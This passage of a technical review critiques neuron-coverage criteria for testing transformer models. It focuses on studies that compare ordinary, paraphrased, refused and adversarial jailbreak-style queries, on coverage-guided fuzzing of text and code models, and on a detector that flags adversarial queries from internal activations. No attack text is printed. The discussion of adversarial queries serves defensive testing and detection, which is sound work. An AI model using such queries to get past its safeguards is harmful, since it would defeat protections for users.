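The base suite has 1,500 ordinary queries from a dataset of everyday instructions. Three larger suites each add 500 queries of one kind: GPT-4 paraphrases of ordinary queries, harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, or adversarial queries, which make harmful requests in a form meant to get an answer anyway. Three further suites each replace 500 ordinary queries with one of these sets, which keeps their size at 1,500.

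Zhou and colleagues consider a criterion good if its coverage rises little with paraphrases, rises clearly with adversarial queries and behaves similarly in all models. They tested NC, TKNC, NLC and two criteria that count whole states. Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts the different combinations of most active neurons, and TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) counts clusters of similar activation vectors. The table shows the average coverage growth over the four models, measured on attention outputs.

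| Criterion | With paraphrases | With refused queries | With adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% |
| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% |
| TFC | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.68% | 44.03% |

Zhou and colleagues prefer NC and TKNC. NLC separates paraphrases from adversarial queries more sharply, but its coverage growth with adversarial queries ranges from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT. They judged stability by the variance of the growth, which makes criteria that grow little look more stable. As a share of average growth, the standard deviation across the four models is 34% for TKNC, 50% for NC, 57% for TFC and 102% for NLC, so NC is hardly more stable than TFC.

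None of the suites adds 500 new ordinary queries to the base suite, but the exchange suites allow an estimate of their effect on NC. If the base suite's average coverage is set to 100, the suite with 1,000 ordinary queries and 500 paraphrases scores 95.96. Paraphrases add 3.16 to all 1,500 ordinary queries, and they add at least as much to 1,000 of them. The 1,000 ordinary queries alone therefore score at most 92.8, so the other 500 add at least 7.2. If coverage grows with the logarithm of the suite's size, another 500 would add about 5 or more. Adversarial queries add almost five times as much as paraphrases, but by this estimate they would add at most three times as much as new ordinary queries.

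Zhou and colleagues treat NC's fall from 100 to 95.96 as evidence in its favour, because paraphrases should make a suite less varied. But they also write that they replaced 500 queries with paraphrases of those same queries. If so, the new suite still contains 1,500 different questions, and the score from a good criterion should not have fallen. A fall would be correct only if the original queries stayed in the suite alongside their paraphrases.

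### Why top-k patterns fail

A top-k pattern lists the *k* most active neurons in every layer. Zhou and colleagues set *k* to 1 because with higher values each new input formed a new pattern. Even with *k* at 1, there are far too many patterns to cover. Llama-2 has 32 layers with 4,096 attention outputs each, which allows 4,096³² patterns, a number with 116 digits.

On attention outputs, the 1,500 ordinary queries formed 1,500 different patterns in both OPT and Llama-2. Adding 500 paraphrases to OPT's suite produced 494 new patterns, and adding 500 adversarial queries produced 498. TKNP is therefore little more than a count of the queries. TFC has the same problem on Gemma, where the base suite formed 65,116 clusters out of a possible 69,000 (46 layers × 1,500 queries).

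The failure did not occur on Llama-2's feed-forward outputs. The ordinary queries formed only 533 patterns, perhaps because the same few coordinates are the largest on many inputs. Paraphrases added 113 patterns, refused queries added 280 and adversarial queries added 483.

The TKNP results also suggest a flaw in the test suites. On attention outputs, the 500 refused queries added exactly 370 patterns in both OPT and Llama-2, although almost all the other queries each formed their own. This is most likely because about 130 of the refused queries were repeats. If so, the table understates how much refused queries increase NC. With 500 distinct refused queries, the increase might be as high as 8.4% instead of 6.23%, still well below the 15.23% for adversarial queries.

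### Attention outputs and feed-forward outputs

To compare layers, Zhou and colleagues define relative coverage growth (RCG) as the additional growth from adversarial queries over that from paraphrases:

$$\mathrm{RCG}=\max\left(\frac{C_{\text{adversarial}}-C_{\text{paraphrases}}}{C_{\text{base}}},\,0\right)$$

*C* is the coverage of the base suite, either alone or with the named addition. For Llama-2's attention outputs, adding adversarial queries increases NC by 18.87% and adding paraphrases increases it by 3.20%, so RCG, the difference, is 15.67%.

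| Model | NC, attention | NC, feed-forward | TKNC, attention | TKNC, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6.00% | 4.29% | 6.10% | 3.43% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.67% | 2.16% | 11.65% | 21.09% |
| Pythia-12B | 19.28% | 0.76% | 10.46% | 6.99% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 7.35% | 0.89% | 11.32% | 3.67% |

Attention outputs have the higher RCG in every case except TKNC on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that attention layers are better places to measure coverage.

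The NC figures exaggerate the difference between attention and feed-forward outputs, because RCG depends on how many neurons the base suite leaves uncovered. On Pythia's feed-forward outputs, the ordinary queries already cover 93% of the neurons, so no addition could raise coverage by more than 7.5%. It is fairer to measure the share of the remaining uncovered neurons that each addition covers. On Pythia, that share is about 22 percentage points higher for adversarial queries than for paraphrases on attention outputs and 10 points higher on feed-forward outputs, so the ratio between the layer types falls from 25 to about 2. On OPT, the gap is smaller for attention outputs (3.5 points) than for feed-forward outputs (4.8). It is still clearly larger for attention outputs on Llama-2 and Gemma.

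The threshold adds to the problem because each model uses a single threshold for both attention and feed-forward layers, and feed-forward outputs seem to vary more. Their published NLC is 2.7 to 8.4 times that of the attention outputs. More feed-forward outputs can therefore pass the threshold on ordinary queries, which leaves less room for their coverage to grow.

Attention's lead is much weaker under TKNC, which has no threshold. For OPT, adversarial queries beat paraphrases by 4.8 percentage points of coverage on attention outputs and 3.0 on feed-forward outputs. The corresponding figures are 4.7 and 8.6 for Llama-2, 2.0 and 1.5 for Pythia, and 0.7 and 0.7 for Gemma. The best evidence that coverage changes more on attention outputs comes from NLC, which has no upper limit. Its RCG is 27% or more on the attention outputs of OPT, Pythia and Gemma, and below 2% on their feed-forward outputs.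 On Llama-2 both are about 3%. However, a few coordinates with large swings could produce such a result, since NLC more than doubled on OPT's attention outputs while NC rose by only 8%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention layers capture relations across the whole input, while feed-forward layers mostly combine local features. At the last token, an attention output directly mixes information from earlier tokens, so unusual wording anywhere in the query can change it. But the residual stream passes the same information to the feed-forward network, and they did not test their explanation. They also left out the feed-forward network's hidden neurons, so their experiment does not show that attention is a better choice than those neurons.

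### From block to block

Zhou and colleagues also calculated RCG separately for each block, their name for a complete transformer layer. For NC, every model has a continuous range of blocks with high values:

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks with high RCG for NC |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 1 to 8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 5 to 21 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 23 to 33 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 46 | 5 to 30 |

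They describe these as intermediate layers, but Pythia's range lies in the last third of the model and hardly overlaps with Llama-2's in relative depth. A tester could not find the best blocks in one model and assume that the corresponding blocks would be best in another. For TKNC, RCG varies much less between blocks and is slightly higher in the first ones.

The contrast between the two criteria suggests that the threshold affects the ranges for NC. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed around zero and the threshold is 0.25, as for Llama-2. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the chance that 1,500 queries cover the neuron is 2%. With 0.08 it is 74%, and with 0.10 it is nearly 100%. Coverage could therefore change much only in blocks whose standard deviation falls within a narrow band. Real activations have more extreme values, so the band is probably wider, but activations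 in Llama-2 grow with depth and must pass through it at some depth. The blocks with high RCG may be those whose activation scale suits the threshold rather than those that best distinguish between queries.

A clustering experiment on Llama-2 supports this caution. Zhou and colleagues took 200 queries of each kind and clustered the outputs of four blocks. In block 4, refused and adversarial queries were grouped together. By block 31, the last one, they had clearly separated from each other and from the ordinary queries, although the range with high RCG for NC ends ten blocks earlier. The paraphrases stayed with the ordinary queries throughout. A neuron with an activation of 0.3 on every ordinary query and 0.9 on every adversarial one would separate the two perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.25 the ordinary queries would already cover it, so the adversarial queries would add no coverage.

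### The query's last token or the answer?

All the results so far come from the last token of the query. To compare it with later tokens, Zhou and colleagues generated the start of each answer, always taking the most probable next token, and calculated RCG at ten consecutive positions starting with the last query token. In the three larger models, RCG fell clearly for both layer types as the answer grew. In OPT, it fluctuated on attention outputs without a noticeable rise and tended to fall on feed-forward outputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the last query token, which also avoids the need to generate an answer.

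They think the differences shrink because larger models write more varied answers. The differences may also shrink because the wording of the query matters less as the model continues its own text. Either way, the result is some evidence against the idea that coverage responds to the fault itself, because harmful content appears only in the answer. It doesn't rule the idea out, since whether a model refuses or complies may be determined before it writes the first word.

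The token that best distinguishes these queries may be a poor choice for finding other faults. For example, if a model starts a factual answer correctly but invents a date in the third sentence, its state at the end of the question may look normal.

### The fault or the form of the query

Adversarial queries differ from ordinary ones in subject, length, template and style, as well as in what they make the model do. A full comparison would cross the harmfulness of the request with the form of the query. These are the available increases in NC on attention outputs:

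| Form | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 5% or more (estimate for new queries) | 6.23% |
| Adversarial template | not tested | 15.23% |

The refused queries are a partial control because their subject matter is similar to that of the adversarial queries. Both come from the same dataset, which pairs each adversarial query with its plain version. Harmful subjects alone therefore don't explain the increase. The remaining difference could come from the template or from the model's behaviour.

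OPT and Pythia help to separate these, because neither has had safety training. They have no trained refusal for an adversarial query to overcome, yet the gap between refused and adversarial queries is there too:

| Model | Safety training | Refused queries | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | no | 3.60% | 7.94% |
| Pythia-12B | no | 7.54% | 24.07% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | yes | 10.37% | 18.87% |
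| Gemma-2-27B-it | yes | 3.40% | 10.05% |

Pythia has the largest gap. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates and instructions, or more diverse outputs, could cause the gap in these two models. The test suites for Llama-2 and Gemma contain the same templates, which probably explain much of the increase there too.

Testing harmless questions in the same templates would show how much of the coverage increase comes from the form of the query. If they also raised NC by about 15%, the form would account for nearly all of the increase. Another control would keep the template fixed and compare adversarial queries that succeeded with those that the model still refused. The published growth rates combine all 500 queries, so they don't separate these two groups. Ren and colleagues ran a similar control for classifiers, using altered texts that leave the prediction unchanged.

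Zhou and colleagues also built a detector, a small neural network that classifies a query as normal or adversarial from the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer. For OPT, this is only 12 numbers per query. They trained the detector on 2,500 queries of each kind, and its accuracy averaged 93.61% over six datasets and three models. It also generalised to adversarial queries from three sources not used in training, with accuracy between 77% and 100%.

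Harmless questions from an unfamiliar source caused more false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the TruthfulQA questions on OPT, 8.6% on Llama-2 and 17.9% on Pythia. A simpler detector based on clusters of hidden states flagged all 817 questions on Llama-2. Internal states can therefore differ because of a query's source rather than a fault. TruthfulQA consists of plain questions, so these tests still don't show how either detector would treat a harmless question in an adversarial template.

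### Distinguishing queries and judging a suite

A coverage criterion that helps a detector classify individual queries doesn't necessarily help a tester decide whether a whole suite is adequate. For example, 500 adversarial queries that all exploit the same weakness may activate many neurons that ordinary queries do not, and so raise coverage considerably, while a dozen other weaknesses remain untested.

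In the exchange suites, replacing 500 of the 1,500 ordinary queries with adversarial ones raises NC by 10.7% on attention outputs, averaged over the four models, but lowers it by 0.5% on feed-forward outputs. Whether the new suite looks better therefore depends on which outputs are measured, and neither result shows whether the adversarial queries find more faults than the tester loses by dropping a third of the ordinary ones.

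Zhou and colleagues use coverage to decide which tests to run first, which is closer to a tester's problem. Their threshold is the average increase in coverage from a single paraphrase, and they prioritize queries above it. On OPT, Llama-2 and Pythia, 73% to 92% of the paraphrases correctly fell below the threshold and 78% to 98% of the adversarial queries fell above it. But the trial contains only the most redundant and the most unusual queries. It has no new, ordinary questions that expose ordinary mistakes, which a tester would least want to lose.

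To test adequacy directly, researchers would need to count the distinct faults found by suites with the same size and mix of query types but different coverage. *RACC* also criticizes the study's criteria for staying at the level of neurons and including nothing designed specifically for language models.

### Layer choice in encoders and vision transformers

The results for decoder-only models do not apply directly to BERT, where the last token has no special role. Most of the scores that Ren and colleagues report for encoders combine all layers. For causality-aware coverage (CC), they used only three layers, relying on an earlier finding from convolutional image classifiers that three are enough. Evidence from image classifiers is weak support for using only three layers in BERT.

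*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used attention layers near the end of a vision transformer, which is also an encoder. The method records which neuron states the training images reach, then gives a new image a low score if that image puts neurons into states that were rare in training. It is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas coverage is usually used to measure how thorough a test suite is.

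A neuron's state in this method depends on its activation *z* and on how strongly it influences the output. With *p* for the model's predicted probabilities and *u* for equal probabilities over all classes, the state is

$$\hat z=\sigma\!\left(z\cdot\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial z}\right)$$

*D*_KL measures how far the prediction is from equal probabilities, and σ here is a sigmoid that maps the product to a value between 0 and 1. The method divides this range into bins. If *O* training images fall into the same bin as the new image, and *O*\* is the number that counts as full coverage, the neuron's score is min(*O*/*O*\*, 1). The method then averages the neuron scores within each layer and sums these averages across layers.

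Multiplying by the gradient cancels any rescaling of a neuron that its outgoing weights undo. It also improved detection, raising the AUROC on the last stage of a ResNet from 89.4% to 94.6%. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues used the attention layers of blocks 9, 10 and 11, the last three of its 12 blocks, and the neurons just before the final classification. They compared ImageNet photographs with images from three other datasets:

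| Unfamiliar images | Neuron activation coverage | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Textures | 94.2% | 92.7% |

The method ranks first only on Textures, but its average over the three datasets is 93.2%, just ahead of the next method at 92.8%. These results show that late attention layers contain useful information about unfamiliar images. They don't establish that these are the best layers to use, because the comparison of layers used ResNets.

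In that comparison, the benefit of adding earlier stages depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, AUROC rose from 58.4% with the last of four stages to 85.3% with the last two and 87.0% with all four. On ImageNet it rose only from 94.6% to 95.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried different stage weights on CIFAR-10 and report that larger weights for deeper stages often worked better, but their best combination gave the first and last stages weights of 0.4 and the third 0.8. Searching for weights on validation data seems safer than assuming the deepest layer matters most.

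The unfamiliar images show objects or textures outside the model's classes, so none of its possible labels is correct. Most test suites are meant to find mistakes on familiar classes, and high scores on this task do not show that the method finds those.

Liu and colleagues also used coverage to choose between versions of a model saved during training. A version scored higher if the training images covered more of its neurons' possible states. On ViT-B/16, they measured only the 768 neurons of block 11's attention layer. Across four image collections, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on an unfamiliar style or location was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for validation accuracy. The versions chosen by coverage averaged 74.1% accuracy, against 73.0% for those chosen by validation accuracy and 76.2% for the best available versions.

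## Does steering test generation by coverage find more failures, and at what cost?

In the largest comparison on transformers, a search guided by coverage found up to 29% more failures than random mutation. Much of this gain could come from editing the same text several times, which the random baseline apparently did not do. The guided search also took longer, and a random search with the same running time might have found just as many failures.

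### How the search works

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs, takes one, mutates it and runs the program on the result. If the mutant raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the queue and later mutates it again. This helps with ordinary software because a fault may lie behind several nested conditions. A single random change rarely gets past all of them, but coverage shows when a mutant has passed the first one.

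Ren and colleagues apply the method to text. They start with 1,000 texts from the test data and stop after 10,000 mutants. Their mutations replace words with synonyms, change the tense or repeat words. They don't swap words, because that could turn a man with a telescope into a telescope with a man. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a text from the queue and generate a set of mutants from it.
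2. Run the model on these mutants and measure coverage.
3. Record each mutant that changes the prediction as a failure, and do not mutate it again.
4. If coverage has risen, add the other mutants to the queue.

The published pseudocode measures coverage once for the whole set of mutants made from a text, so if one mutant raises coverage, all the others that didn't fail join the queue with it. The paper doesn't give the size of the set, although this affects how much coverage can guide the search. If each text produced ten mutants and the program worked through the queue in order, the original 1,000 texts would use up the entire budget, and the program would never mutate a mutant. With five per text, half of the budget would remain for mutating the queued mutants.

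### Ten thousand mutants

For classification, Ren and colleagues compared random mutation with four guided searches. The combined search keeps mutants if any of the three criteria rises.

| Search | Failures in 10,000 | Gain over random | Gain in standard errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | | | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 15 | 0.3 | 97 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 226 | 4.3 | 115 s |
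| SNAC | 1,801 | 212 | 4.0 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 456 | 8.4 | 265 s |

The fourth column is a calculation from the published counts. If the mutants were independent, the standard error of the difference between two searches with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ would be

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\,p_1(1-p_1)+10{,}000\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For NC and random mutation this is about 52 failures, so a gain of 15 is no evidence that NC helps.

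The other gains are less certain than they look, because mutants of the same text tend to fail or survive together. With ten mutants per text and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard error would be 2.3 times as large, and NBC's gain would fall to 1.8 standard errors. Using the same 1,000 texts in both searches would offset some of this increase in error. The paper doesn't name the model or dataset behind these counts, or report variation between runs.

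The combined search has the clearest lead, at 4.56 percentage points or 29% more failures. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35% instead.) Ren and colleagues attribute this to the three criteria capturing complementary aspects of the model's behaviour. However, SNAC cannot add anything to NBC, because a neuron that exceeds its upper limit for the first time raises both scores, so NBC already keeps every mutant that SNAC would keep. The combined search therefore differs from the NBC search only through mutants that raise NC alone, and NC was almost useless by itself. If there are few such mutants, the gap of 230 failures between the two searches mostly reflects variation between runs. Variation that large would also cast doubt on the other results, since NBC's whole lead over random mutation is 226 failures.

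### Better selection or more edits?

The paper describes the baseline as random mutations of the initial dataset, which suggests that each baseline mutant is one step from an original text. Guided mutants can be many steps away. If a film review contains two positive words, the model's prediction may change only after both are replaced. A search that makes one replacement per text can't find this failure, but any search that mutates its own mutants can, whether or not it uses coverage to choose them.

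Coverage may not have been very selective, either. Suppose a neuron's values on the test texts *T* and the reference texts *R* come from the same distribution. The chance that the next text is the first to push the neuron above its range is then

$$\frac{|T|+1}{|T|+1+|R|}-\frac{|T|}{|T|+|R|}=\frac{|R|}{(|T|+|R|)(|T|+|R|+1)}$$

With 5,000 reference texts and the 64,512 neurons counted in BERT, the first text after the 1,000 seeds would add about nine neurons to SNAC coverage on average. After 10,000 more texts, the average would still be above one. A mutant needs to cover only one new neuron to enter the queue, so a large share of the mutants may enter under SNAC and NBC. The true share is lower than these averages suggest, because mutants resemble their parents and a few unusual texts may account for many of the new neurons.

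NC probably keeps far fewer mutants. At thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, ordinary texts already saturate NC on BERT, so hardly any mutant could raise the score, though Ren and colleagues don't report the threshold they used for this search. A search that keeps few mutants behaves much like random mutation. This would explain why NC finds about as many failures as random mutation while NBC and SNAC find more, even if coverage doesn't direct the search towards faults.

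The missing control is a search that keeps non-failing mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided search. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to the search gradually discarding mutants that cause nothing new and building on the others. If they are right, the guided search should clearly beat this control. A trial by Zhou and colleagues on adversarial queries came closer to this comparison, because both searches built on their own earlier results. The coverage-guided search did better, but the trial began with only five queries.

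### Are the additional failures real?

Ren and colleagues do not report checking whether the mutants keep their meaning, and they report no such check for their altered texts either. They define a failure as a text with a similar meaning and a different output, but the algorithm they describe checks only the output.

Even one edit can change the correct answer. "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" are different questions, so a model that stops treating them as duplicates after the change of tense is correct. Repeated edits increase this risk. Synonym replacement could turn "a fine plot" into "a thin plot" and then into "a weak plot". A thesaurus would support each step, but the last phrase is negative, and a model that labels it negative is right. Since the guided search can make more edits per text, it probably produces more of these false failures than the baseline.

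The same doubt applies to translation and summarisation, where Ren and colleagues measure the fall in BLEU, a score for the overlap between the model's output and a reference text. Random mutation lowered BLEU by 7.11%. Guidance by NC, NBC and SNAC lowered it by 7.56%, 7.94% and 7.61%, and the combination by 10.65%. But if a mutation repeats a word in the source and the model translates it twice, BLEU against the old reference falls even though the translation is accurate. A larger fall can therefore result from larger changes to the source text rather than worse output.

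A tester could check a random sample of failures from each search by hand. If people judged 90% of the failures from the random search and 70% of those from the combined search to be real, the counts of real failures would be 1,430 and 1,432, and the combined search would have almost no advantage.

### Models that read program code

This is less of a problem for program code, because a tool can change a program's text without changing what the program does. In *CoCoFuzzing*, Wei, Huang and colleagues tested three models that read Java methods. NeuralCodeSum, a transformer, describes a method in an English sentence. CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC, which are not transformers, predict a method's name.

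The fuzzer has ten mutation operators:

- One declares a variable that the program never uses.
- Two disguise a number, for example by adding and subtracting the same amount or by adding zero.
- One duplicates an assignment.
- Five insert code that never runs, in the form of an if, if-else, switch, for or while statement.
- One renames a variable.

For each program, the fuzzer applies all ten operators separately and counts the neurons that each mutant activates for the first time. It keeps the mutant with the most newly activated neurons and repeats this on that mutant, for up to three rounds. A neuron counts as active if its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.4. Wei and colleagues chose three rounds to keep the programs realistic. Superfluous code made up 9% of the resulting code on average after one mutation and 60% after ten, while earlier research had found about 28%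 in real projects.

The search resets its record of active neurons for each program, so the same neurons can count towards the scores of two programs. It therefore rewards distance from the original program more than coverage of the whole test suite. Resetting the record also protects the search from saturation.

The baseline applies three randomly chosen operators in succession and keeps the mutant after each one. Like the guided search, it therefore accumulates edits, which makes it a better control than the text baseline.

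| Model and score | Original programs | Random mutation | Guided mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum, BLEU | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 |
| CODE2SEQ, F1 | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 |
| CODE2VEC, F1 | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 |

Guidance lowered performance further on all three models. (F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of the true name's words that are recovered.) On the transformer, however, most of the drop occurs without guidance, and adding a single unreachable if statement to every program reduces BLEU to 6.02, slightly below the guided result.

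Guided search seems to do better partly because it chooses stronger operators. The five that insert unreachable code make up 71% of its choices on NeuralCodeSum and 78% and 79% on the other two models, compared with 50% if it chose all ten equally often. Applied once each, these five lower NeuralCodeSum's BLEU to 6.55 on average, so a random search limited to them would probably come close to the guided result of 6.20. On CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC, the same average is 61.5 and 44.1, well above the guided results, but those results include programs with up to three edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

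The random result for NeuralCodeSum is also doubtful. Its BLEU score, 8.59, is the same as the published score for adding one unused variable. When Wei and colleagues repeated that change ten times at different places in the programs, BLEU averaged 7.10 and stayed within 0.28 of that average. One of the two 8.59 scores may therefore be a copying error.

Wei and colleagues then added mutants to a training set of 10,000 programs and retrained each model. NeuralCodeSum's BLEU on unmodified test programs rose from 16.50 to 20.32 with random mutants and to 22.30 with guided ones. Guided mutants also did better than random ones on the other two models, by 1.85 points of F1 on CODE2SEQ and 0.35 on CODE2VEC. Data augmentation with MNCOVER, by contrast, did no better than random additions. However, Wei and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training runs.

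### Would random search find more in the same time?

The guided search for code runs the model on ten mutants to keep one. A random search could test ten times as many programs with the same number of model runs. The guided search also discards outputs it has already computed. Because the mutations preserve the program's behaviour, the tester knows the right answer for all ten mutants and could keep every one on which the model does badly, without examining any neurons.

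Wei and colleagues report that 1,000 programs take about 10 hours, or 36 seconds each. Elsewhere they give a range of 6 hours to a day, depending on the model. They identify the coverage calculation as the bottleneck because it requires moving and storing large numbers of activations.

Ren and colleagues give no time for random mutation, and it is unclear whether their times for guided search are totals or additional time. If they are totals, random mutation should take at most the 97 seconds of the NC search, since it does only part of the work. It would need about 12,870 mutants to find 2,045 failures at its usual rate, which would take at most 125 seconds, less than half the 265 seconds of the combined search. The NBC search would take about as long as random mutation for the same number of failures, at 115 seconds compared with at most 111.

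If the times are additional, the combined search takes 265 seconds longer than random mutation, and random mutation needs 2,870 more mutants to match its results. Random mutation would be faster if each extra mutant takes less than 0.09 seconds. A modern graphics processor classifies a short text with BERT in much less time than that, so random mutation would probably be faster on small models under either reading of the times.

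For translation and summarisation, the guided searches took from 2,146 seconds with NC to 7,702 seconds (more than two hours) with all three criteria. Ren and colleagues attribute the increase to larger models and longer outputs. They expect larger batches and parallel computation to reduce it, though these would also speed up random mutation.

### Memory and storage

A criterion's memory use depends mostly on whether it considers neurons individually or in pairs. The table applies Ren and colleagues' formulas to their four groups of neurons per layer. In Llama-2-7B, three of the groups have 4,096 neurons each, and the fourth, the feed-forward hidden layer, has 11,008.

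| Criterion | What the program stores | BERT-base | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | one flag per neuron | 64,512 | 745,472 |
| NBC or SNAC | range and flag per neuron | 193,536 | 2.2 million |
| KMNC, 100 bins | range and 100 flags per neuron | 6.6 million | 76 million |
| NLC | covariance matrix per group | 134 million | 5.5 billion |

In each layer, the matrix for Llama-2's 11,008 hidden neurons has 121 million entries, compared with 9.4 million for BERT's 3,072. At four bytes per entry, NLC needs about 0.5 GB for BERT and 22 GB for Llama-2. A large server can hold that, but many graphics cards can't hold it alongside the model. Storing only half of each matrix would reduce the memory needed, because the two halves are identical.

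NLC needs less arithmetic if the tester first averages activations over each text. Updating all of Llama-2's matrices then takes about 5.5 billion multiplications per text, less than the roughly 6.6 billion the model needs for every token it reads. Treating each token as a separate sample would nearly double the computation needed to run the model. CC is much slower. Zhou and colleagues put its running time at hundreds of times that of NC and left it out.

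Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 queries, or 650 MB per query. Measuring coverage requires far less storage. The attention and feed-forward outputs of Llama-2 at one token are 262,144 numbers, or about 1 MB, so the outputs at the last tokens of 8,000 queries would fit into 8.4 GB. A program that updates its coverage flags after each query doesn't need to store even these. Saving all the hidden states lets researchers try other criteria, layers and tokens later without running the model again.

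### Are KMNC, NBC and SNAC feasible for large models?

Zhou and colleagues excluded these three criteria because finding each neuron's range on all the training data would take too long, and they warned that a smaller sample might make the criteria less effective. Ren and colleagues nevertheless used all three on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

A program can find each neuron's range with little storage by keeping a running minimum and maximum and discarding everything else. For Llama-2 that takes about 6 MB, however many texts the program reads. Time is a bigger problem if "training data" means the text on which developers first trained the model, because running the model on all of that text would take roughly a third of the computation of the original training.

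The two groups can also mean different things by training data. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on classification datasets of 25,000 to 550,000 training texts, and running the model over one of these datasets is practical. A general chat model has no comparably small dataset that defines its ordinary use.

They may not have used even these datasets in full. Their definitions set the ranges on the training set, but they also mention choosing sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 empirically, and their SNAC scores are consistent with a reference sample of about 5,000. They therefore showed that the criteria run on a 7-billion-parameter model when the ranges are estimated from a sample, which Zhou and colleagues did not deny.

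Sampling changes what the boundary criteria measure, because the score then depends heavily on the ratio of test texts to reference texts. A tester can use a sample to compare suites of equal size if the reference texts stay the same, but the score no longer measures how far a suite goes beyond the training data.

KMNC depends less on the size of the reference sample, because most activations fall well inside the range and adding a few extreme values moves the bin edges only slightly, unless one of them is very large. In a guided search, the sample size also affects how many mutants enter the queue under NBC and SNAC. For the first text after 1,000 seeds, the formula above gives an average of 16 new SNAC neurons in BERT with 1,000 reference texts and 0.7 with 95,000. A search using the smaller sample would therefore queue many ordinary mutants, while one using the larger sample would queue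 only more unusual ones.
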